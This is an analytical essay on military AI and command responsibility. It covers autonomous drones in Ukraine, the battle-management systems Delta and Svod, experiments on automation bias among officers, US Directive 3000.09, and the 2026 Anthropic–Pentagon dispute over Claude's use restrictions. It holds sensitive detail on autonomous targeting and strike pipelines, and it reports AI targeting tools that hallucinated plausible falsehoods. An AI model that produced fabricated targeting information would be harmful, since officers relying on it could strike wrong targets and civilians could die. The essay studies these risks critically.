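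With a drone of this kind, people make all the important choices early. They decide to attack the warehouses, launch the drone and steer it there. The pilot marks a target on the screen and the software locks on, looking for the same object in each new camera image and steering towards it. If a jammer cuts the link, an ordinary drone drifts off or crashes, but this one keeps flying towards the target.

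Suppose the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and the pilot locks on from 500 metres away. Locking on is the last decision a person has to make, and the drone will hit the target 18 seconds later. If the link fails 200 metres from the target, the pilot has had about 11 seconds to change his mind, provided the designers let him override the lock, and nobody can call off the attack in the last seven.

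Seven seconds without control is not unusual in war, since gunners cannot recall an artillery shell and its flight often takes longer. But the drone's software adds a risk, because it may lose the marked truck behind a tree and pick up a different vehicle on the other side. The attack would then no longer follow from the pilot's order.

### Finishing an attack and choosing a target

The software in an "AI drone" can do any of several jobs. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes navigation without satellites, in which the drone compares the roads and rivers below with stored images. A search-and-attack drone chooses its own target, but software that only navigates or handles the final approach need not. Ukraine's TFL-1, an example of final-approach software, can continue without a data link after a person has chosen the target.

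| Type of drone | What people choose | What the software chooses | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV | The target and the path to it | Nothing | Just before impact |
| Final guidance | The target | How to steer to it | Usually seconds before impact |
| Search and attack | A place and the kinds of target | The particular target | Possibly before launch |

Final guidance is now common. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* still found that neither side was using AI drones on a large scale. According to Axe, FPV drones began to get AI targeting in large numbers in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *“100% of front-line drones will have computer vision,” says Ukraine military* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counts more than 70 systems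 with AI or computer vision that are already striking targets. Horowitz and colleagues expect Ukraine to make five to six million drones and other robotic systems in 2026, but there is no reliable figure for how many can finish an attack alone.

AI has raised the accuracy of FPV strikes from between 30 and 50 per cent to around 80 per cent, according to Kirichenko (2025). At those rates, a unit that once needed two or three drones per hit would now need five for every four hits. That explains why commanders want the software, though a high hit rate does not mean the drones hit the right targets.

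The Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, is harder to classify. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them against targets inside Russia in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that a Hornet can recognise and select a Russian truck without a connection to the pilot. If so, some Hornets are search-and-attack weapons. The figure of 10,000 doesn't show how many were used this way, because a strike in which the pilot picked the truck and the software only steered would also count as AI-guided. The difference matters a lot for the chain of command, because a 200-kilometre flight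 at 150 kilometres an hour takes 80 minutes, and the last human decision could come at the start.

In June 2026, Valle (2026) wrote in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots in Ukraine still flew their drones to the target by hand, and that full autonomy was hardly desirable militarily. On 6 July, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that its operators had programmed it to fly to that station, where it chose its exact target, probably propane tanks, but hit a wall on the way in.

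Ukrainian investigators found a camera and a small Nvidia computer in the Molniya drones, but no antenna. They could read the stored terrain images and the code listing what the drone should attack. (The wreckage that Kramer's newspaper photographed came from two other drones, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out.)

The machine chose only between objects at a single petrol station. Somebody had already decided to send explosives to that station, which was in a city, and local air-defence officers say Russia was deliberately aiming at civilian objects there. The chain of command may have worked exactly as intended, but an unbroken chain does not make an order lawful.

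### Who sees what in Delta

Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, began as a shared digital map made by volunteers who had started experimenting with reconnaissance drones in 2014. For *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) watched a Ukrainian regiment use Delta from an underground command post. When a Russian soldier appeared on a drone's video, a duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and a marker appeared on the map of every nearby unit. Within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

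An officer who clicks on a marked howitzer can see when it was first spotted and which units have already attacked it. Artillery units used to learn of such targets through a series of radio calls. A battalion chief of staff said that the time from report to first shot had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. Some of the minutes saved had been mere delay, but each call had also given somebody a chance to ask whether the target was right.

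Senior officers see much of the same information. Delta streams drone video to command centres, and its Mission Control module lets higher headquarters assign areas to units and manage their drones' flight paths, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026) says Mission Control produces summaries for every level from the company to the General Staff and the ministry. Troops recorded 200,218 hits in June 2026, almost twice as many as in January.

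Those records replace paper reports and also feed a programme that awards points to drone units for confirmed hits. The ministry can therefore influence what a crew attacks without giving it an order. This may work well when the ministry and the local commander have the same priorities, but when they differ, a crew might attack higher-scoring targets instead of the one its commander wants hit.

Delta's software also searches the video for targets. It detects equipment in an average of 2.2 seconds, with 70 per cent accuracy, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*. If that means three in ten identifications are wrong, a person still has to check the image before sending a drone.

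### Svod and the tools Russia already uses

In August 2025, Russia announced Svod, a system meant to combine data from drones, satellites and other sources into one picture for commanders at different levels. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Russian military scholars who put their army one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in early 2025. An earlier Russian system had failed because its data links were unreliable and easily jammed. Russia planned to give Svod to battalions in two armies in April 2026 and to all branches by September, according to 112.ua. Its AI appears mostly to filter data and rank targets, according to the NATO C2COE's *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*.

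Russian units already widely use a simpler system, Glaz/Groza. A drone operator puts a crosshair on a target and clicks once. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a teammate's tablet, where Groza calculates how to aim the guns. A fire direction officer passes the result to the gunners. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. According to CSIS, the process once took hours and now takes a few minutes. A small group can find and shell a target without a general handling the data.

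At the same time, Russia's defence ministry is building a database that links drone footage to each pilot's personal number. Instructors can follow a pilot's results over time, and pilots cannot easily invent successes. So the Russian army is also getting better at acting without its senior leaders and at letting them monitor individual soldiers.

Outsiders can also exploit shared systems, and a false marker on a map that everyone trusts could mislead both a private and a president. Russian soldiers used AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, until a doctored version began sending their locations and contacts to somebody else. President Zelenskyy has said that Russia manipulates information from Delta, and Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances* reports that this made Kyiv's partners believe Ukraine was losing ground.

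### Does shared data centralise command?

Simonetti and Tripodi feared that leaders would move distant units like chess pieces. They give a reason to expect this even in armies whose official doctrine is mission command: in their view, engineers build command networks for detailed control from distant headquarters, regardless of doctrine. Mission Control is good evidence for this view, since it lets a higher headquarters manage the path of a single drone.

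*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues, to the contrary, that the original Prussian reason for mission command, that one person could no longer direct the whole battle, should apply even more strongly as AI makes war faster. On this view, only the commander's intent needs to come from the centre, and good information helps a junior officer carry it out. In the regiment that Méheut and Konovalova visited, a duty officer brought in two other units by sharing a location and a video, which supports this argument. Even Svod is partly a response to rigid top-down command, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called “Svod”* (2026).

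Evidence from Delta supports both sides, which suggests that software alone doesn't settle the matter. A colonel who can watch a platoon's drone feed can take over the attack, or see that the platoon is doing fine and leave it alone. Much depends on what the army rewards and who is allowed to change what in the system.

Senior officers also have limited attention. Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. If 100 staff officers each watched 20 of them, they would see less than 3 per cent. Leaders can therefore micromanage a few attacks but not the whole war, unless software chooses which attacks they look at. That software would have considerable influence over what they worry about.

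Jamming is the strongest practical reason for mission command. The NATO centre warns that Svod could quickly lose its advantage if an enemy disrupts its data links. A lieutenant can carry on without those links if he or she knows the purpose of the mission, but will struggle if used to following detailed instructions on a screen.

But shared data may not give that lieutenant much real freedom. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that junior leaders under time pressure will show automation bias. An army could then think it had moved decisions from generals to lieutenants when it had in effect handed them to a program. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* adds that spreading decisions across a network can blur who is responsible for them. Logs could help if they recorded who approved each attack as carefully as Delta records hits.

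### Losing contact without breaking the chain

Suppose a captain expects jamming overnight. She tells a lieutenant to hold a bridge until six in the morning, to fire only on military vehicles coming from the east, and to stop if he hears of a ceasefire from any reliable source. The radio fails at midnight. At two the lieutenant destroys an armoured vehicle, and at six he walks back and reports it. Nobody can reach him for six hours, but the chain of command holds because the captain planned for losing contact and set limits on what he could do, and because the lieutenant understood her purpose and can answer for his actions.

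The chain of command would have broken if the captain had given no instructions for a lost link and the lieutenant had made up his own mission. It could also break with a perfect radio connection if the lieutenant ignored the captain's orders.

A drone that loses contact with its pilot seven seconds before impact needs little advance instruction, because the pilot has already chosen the target and not much can change in that time. A drone that searches for an hour needs a narrow employment framework, including conditions for aborting the mission that it can check by itself. If it has no receiver, it cannot get news of a ceasefire, so the only safe remedy is a short time limit.

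Planning for a drone to lose contact is not enough if its orders are too broad. In a single test about two years ago, a Ukrainian team sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed* (2026). In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian industry figure, says "there is no connection to the drone at all" and no video.

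The team knew it would have no contact with the drones, and its instructions were clear. An investigator could find out who launched the drones. But the people who launched them could not have known whether the drones would kill a rifleman, a medic or a soldier trying to surrender, and they could not watch the attack or stop it. They had ordered a use of force that they did not understand in any detail, so the chain of command was broken from the moment of launch.

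Ukrainian leaders disagree on how much autonomy drones should have. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a deputy defence minister said that the final decision should rest with a human. UNITED24 Media (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, a senior official, called for drones "capable of independently identifying targets". Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until that summer, said that Ukraine was testing such systems in Russian-occupied Crimea.

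## Experiments on whether officers check what the machine proposes

A government that promises to leave the final decision to a person assumes that the person will check what the software proposes. Wars provide poor evidence of this, because armies seldom count how many wrong targets their officers approved. In an experiment, researchers can make the advice wrong on purpose and count how many people follow it.

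### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest of these experiments used civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France, to identify aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and the person could change or keep their first one. The researchers described the team member as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether its recommendation was right.

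People switched 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people who knew the least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the same pattern holds for officers, a short course on AI might make them more trusting than no course, though Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and did not train anyone.

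Switching is also a loose measure of automation bias, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. On average, people got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so many of them could not have checked the recommendation properly even if they had tried.

Everyone in this experiment committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer who reviews a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. It is probably easier to defend a judgement you have already made than to form an independent one after seeing the machine's. If so, the experiment understates how readily officers in a real headquarters would go along with their software.

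### Officers' stated trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College, a group from which the American military will draw its future generals and admirals. In one experiment, described in Lushenko (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, officers read about an AI used either on the battlefield or for strategy and overseen by either humans or machines. They then rated their trust in it and support for it from one to five.

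Trust was 18.8 per cent lower for strategic AI under machine oversight, and 10.5 per cent lower for strategic AI under human oversight, than among officers who read a scenario without these details. The officers gave the most support to battlefield AI under machine oversight, and they supported it more than they trusted it. Lushenko thinks they may feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare they would not prefer, because they expect faster attacks to win. This is worrying for a chain of command, since an officer who privately doubts a system may still go along with it.

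In the other experiment, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, gave officers nine randomly assembled descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war. On a scale from zero to one, their trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with people. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.47 for those that killed the most civilians. Officers also trusted AI more under American or international regulation than under none.

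Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers have sensible views about which machines deserve trust, but the survey gave them no recommendation to check. Lushenko also acknowledges that a survey lacks the anxiety and lost sleep of a crisis. An officer could sincerely rate a system at 0.59 and still approve its fortieth target of the night without reading the file. The study is less about strategy than its title suggests, because the scenario has the Army adopting a new technology against an enemy, and the descriptions concern matters such as strikes, precision and casualties.

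### West Point cadets and wrong advice

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from a printed guide, so anyone who switched to a wrong answer had failed to check.

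| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Chance of following the AI when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9 per cent makes the cadets look better than they were, because it is a share of all the trials and the AI was wrong in only about half of them. The 8.3 per cent is more useful because it covers only the trials in which the AI was wrong. If software proposed 1,000 targets and 50 were wrong, reviewers who performed like the cadets would approve about four of the wrong ones, and reviewers who performed like the civilians would approve about nine.

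The last row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues treat it as evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, and conclude that cadets are as prone to it as civilians. They say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each would have had only about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis includes 516. The row therefore probably includes many cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

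Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. Other differences between the groups could explain the gap. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and got 52 per cent of practice aircraft right, against the cadets' 77 per cent. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but people who are good at a task may differ in other ways. The cadets were also volunteers earning a little course credit for a survey that took about 12 minutes, in conditions very different from those an officer faces at the end of a night shift.

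The experiment covers only one kind of mistake, acting on bad advice. It could not test whether people overlook a danger because the machine has not flagged it. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an army could order its staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. If officers obeyed, their superiors would be responsible for the error.

### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested quick decisions about whether to shoot. In 2024 they showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. The cadets aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot if they saw hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

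Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. In one set of clips, the stranger held either a rifle or a camera. If one reads the published coefficients as an ordinary logistic model, cadets watching the sharper footage chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the object was a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when it was a camera. They badly needed help with the camera clips, and there is no sign that correct labels provided it.

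Dobos and colleagues had warned all the cadets that labels could be wrong, and they think this may have led some to ignore the labels. Since every cadet heard the warning, nobody can tell how much it mattered. With a sample of only 81, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

In the American and Australian experiments, the researchers scripted the machine's advice rather than using a working AI, so the results don't go out of date in the usual way when models improve. But they don't cover what a language model adds, such as a fluent justification for its proposal and a quick answer to an officer's objection.

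### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran the experiments that most closely resemble a real targeting cell. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they rebuilt the interface of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Their abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

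*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

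This is the best evidence so far against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. The sample is large and made up of military personnel, and the screen resembled a real one. Shereshevsky is right that many scholars had repeated the assumption without testing it.

But participants can prefer human sources without checking proposals carefully. If they approved, say, 70 per cent of the strikes proposed by analysts and 60 per cent of those proposed by software, without examining any of them, they would still show algorithm aversion.

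The result also seems to conflict with the account of the Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Both could be accurate, since that officer was under pressure to be quick, while people in an experiment know that researchers are studying them and that nobody will die. Shereshevsky himself sees a deeper risk in the scale and speed of target production, which he and a colleague have analysed in theory but not tested. An experiment on individual strikes does not measure how several weeks of them affect an officer's judgement.

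### When the machine's plans are better

In September 2025 the US Air Force compared AI tools with military professionals at a trial in Las Vegas called DASH 3. Both drew up courses of action, plans that set out which forces to send, their route, their fuel and the risk. Nellis Air Force Base reports that the best tool produced plans in under a minute, 97 per cent of them viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

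The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, and that Air Force training does not typically cover the kind of scenario used. Staff working on a familiar problem might have done much better. Still, the gap is very large, and it complicates the advice to keep overruling the machine. If an officer in that trial had rejected machine plans at random and used staff plans instead, about half of the replacements would have been unusable.

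The officer's job would be to find the three bad plans in every hundred. A tool that makes one plan a minute produces 60 in an hour, about two of them bad, but a reviewer who spends five minutes on each can read only 12. The tool's good record makes this harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

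An earlier trial in the series, in July 2025, tested AI tools for targeting. The tools showed promise but also hallucinated, producing plausible falsehoods, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The Department of War says researchers collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork, and that AI sped up decisions while keeping humans at the centre. A commander deciding whether to rely on such a tool would mainly want to know how many of the hallucinations the operators caught.

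### Remedies that researchers have tested

Giving people more information about the machine's sources has the clearest effect. In the Israeli study, it removed the preference for human analysts, and the abstract says it also led to more thoughtful evaluations. But this reduces excessive distrust, and it could make excessive trust worse. Before the strike on the school in Minab, an officer who asked for more detail might have received it from the same outdated record, which would have made the target look better supported. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review of research outside the military, write that the best designs push people to verify the machine's output independently. Poor explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

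Describing the AI as extensively tested also raised switching by 1.7 percentage points among the 9,000 civilians. West Point cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. It was a reasonable response to the label, but the researchers had chosen right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, and a supplier's exaggerated claims would presumably have swayed the cadets just as much.

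A more specific label might help. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants commanders to qualify AI agents task by task, as they do with people. He points to a model that completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a task that takes a person ten seconds. An officer who knew that would check the model's work in different places. (Nichols bases the proposal partly on the AI agents he runs in his basement as a hobby, so it is an idea rather than a test.)

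The evidence on training is weaker than it first appears. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, but nobody gave a course to some cadets and withheld it from others. The US Army's Patriot crews kept making similar mistakes in tests after their training changed, which is discouraging.

### Remedies that still need a test

None of these researchers tested a forced delay, a second reviewer, planted errors or a record of rejected options.

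A forced delay would keep the "approve" button locked for, say, two minutes. The nearest evidence comes from the harder rounds of the aircraft task, in which people had less time and switched 3.4 percentage points more often. But the researchers also hid more of the aircraft in those rounds, so the effect of time alone is unknown. A delay would do little for an officer who has nothing new to look at, and a crew facing an incoming missile would not have time for one. Its main benefit might be that it would slow a bombing campaign. At the pace of the first weeks in Gaza, nearly 430 targets a day, two minutes each would take up more than 14 hours of officers' time a day.

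A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each follows wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and they judge independently, both will miss the same error less than 1 per cent of the time. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, or relies on the same database, both could still miss the error close to 8 per cent of the time. To keep the judgments independent, an army could have the second reviewer assess the target before seeing the machine's or the first reviewer's conclusion.

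Planting errors means slipping known false targets into the queue and counting how many the staff catch. This seems the most promising of the four, because it would measure a real headquarters at work, with tired officers and impatient superiors. If a staff missed eight of 100 planted errors, its true miss rate would probably lie between about 4 and 15 per cent, which is precise enough to act on. The obvious difficulties are that the software must reliably withdraw every planted target before anyone can attack it, and that the false targets must resemble real mistakes closely enough that officers do not learn to recognise them.

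Records of rejected options would show a commander what each officer refused, why, and how long the decision took. If a captain has refused none of 400 proposals, the software may be good or the captain may have stopped reading them, and the decision times would help show which. The records could also protect a captain who overruled the machine for a sound reason but turned out to be wrong.

That protection may matter more than the experiments suggest, because the West Point cadets who kept their own answers did not have to explain them to a colonel. There is little evidence on how much responsibility officers feel when a machine has advised them. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, studied the related question of how much the American public blames drone operators for civilian deaths at different levels of autonomy. A serving officer probably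 worries more about their immediate superior's reaction than the public's.

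## United States rules and the dispute over a supplier's limits

American policy places one of its main checks on autonomous weapons before engineers develop a weapon and again before troops receive it. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive covers what officials may approve, but not whether a supplier may set its own limits. That question came up in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for two purposes.

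### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive counts a weapon that picks its own targets as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a group, but not a model of tank in general.

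A Ukrainian drone that flies itself for the last few seconds towards a truck the pilot has marked would therefore be semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to destroy any truck on a stretch of road would be autonomous.

The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and world leaders often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop, though none exists. Human Rights Watch (2023) thinks the revision missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity, since it kept the 2012 wording. That criticism is fair, because an official could call almost any amount of judgement appropriate. But a rule that a person must approve every shot would leave a ship helpless against a salvo of missiles. Some of the directive's other conditions are also more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander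 intended, and if it can't, it must break off or seek the operator's input. Operators must have a clear procedure for switching functions off.

These conditions serve much the same purpose as the French employment framework. Unlike France, the United States does not renounce any type of autonomous weapon in the directive, and instead relies on senior officials to reject unacceptable ones.

### Who has to approve a weapon

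Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must approve it again before troops receive it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The under secretaries are civilians and the vice chairman is a serving officer. Several kinds of weapon are exempt.

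| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | No |
| Defends a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attack by engaging equipment, under an operator's supervision | No |
| Defends a deployed drone or uncrewed vessel in the same supervised way | No |
| Uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | No |
| Searches an area and attacks the tanks it finds there | Yes |

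Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a valley for an hour and attacks any tank of a certain model. The three reviewers first check that the design lets a commander limit the time and area, that it accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before the drone reaches a unit, the reviewers check the test results and whether engineers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour. The secretary of the Army must certify that the operators have been trained. The commander must then use the drone only as approved. Sending it after trucks in a city would probably require a new review, since the targets and surroundings would differ.

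If the drone then attacked a bus, an investigator could trace the decision past the operator to named people in Washington, though the directive sets no penalty for an official who approves a bad weapon. By contrast, after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, no published inquiry held anyone responsible for the design and training decisions made years before. However, a Patriot battery firing automatically at incoming missiles seems to qualify for the directive's exemption for defending bases. An exempt weapon must still go through testing and a legal review, and officials must record why it is exempt, but the senior reviewers do not have to approve it.

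In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review at the request of any of the reviewers. The design must still allow for human judgement, but senior officials no longer check that it does. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or any that were had received waivers. The second possibility would be more troubling, because the Pentagon would have waived the review every time it applied.

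### What changed in 2026

The directive is Pentagon policy, not an act of Congress, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. An official called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. The next revision may go further. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum, probably the same order, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). That deadline has passed, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update, so the 2023 text probably still applied in December 2026.

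Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, has been changing who runs these weapons. In the summer he created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later an internal memo set deadlines for working out the details of the proposal (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

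Under the directive, combatant commanders must make sure that nobody uses an autonomous weapon in ways it wasn't approved for, so the head of the new command would have that duty too. But a commander at Central Command is already responsible for strikes in the Middle East. If the new command supplied the drones and Central Command chose the mission, the Pentagon would need to decide in advance which commander is responsible if a drone attacks the wrong target.

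The most important change for suppliers came earlier, on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth issued an AI strategy in which he ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". The order appears in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the relationship. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed military users to do things it forbade its ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber operations, but it kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance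 of Americans".

Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, for three months. (Michael's office is one of those that review autonomous weapons.)

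The negotiations became more hostile after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns about its technology's role in the operation with Palantir, the company behind Maven. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

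On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

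Amodei refused on the 26th. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then banned military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. That same afternoon, Trump gave the final order to attack Iran, and Maven, which included Claude, helped prepare the first day's targets.

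Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email makes it hard to believe that Michael thought he was negotiating with a saboteur.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Section 3252, on national security systems | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
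|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. The government had first argued that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a back door. By August it had backed away from that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

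In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. In September the majority upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law.

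Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", listed beside words such as "sabotage", had to mean something deceptive. She thought Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems to fit the neighbouring words better, since both "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe hostile acts.

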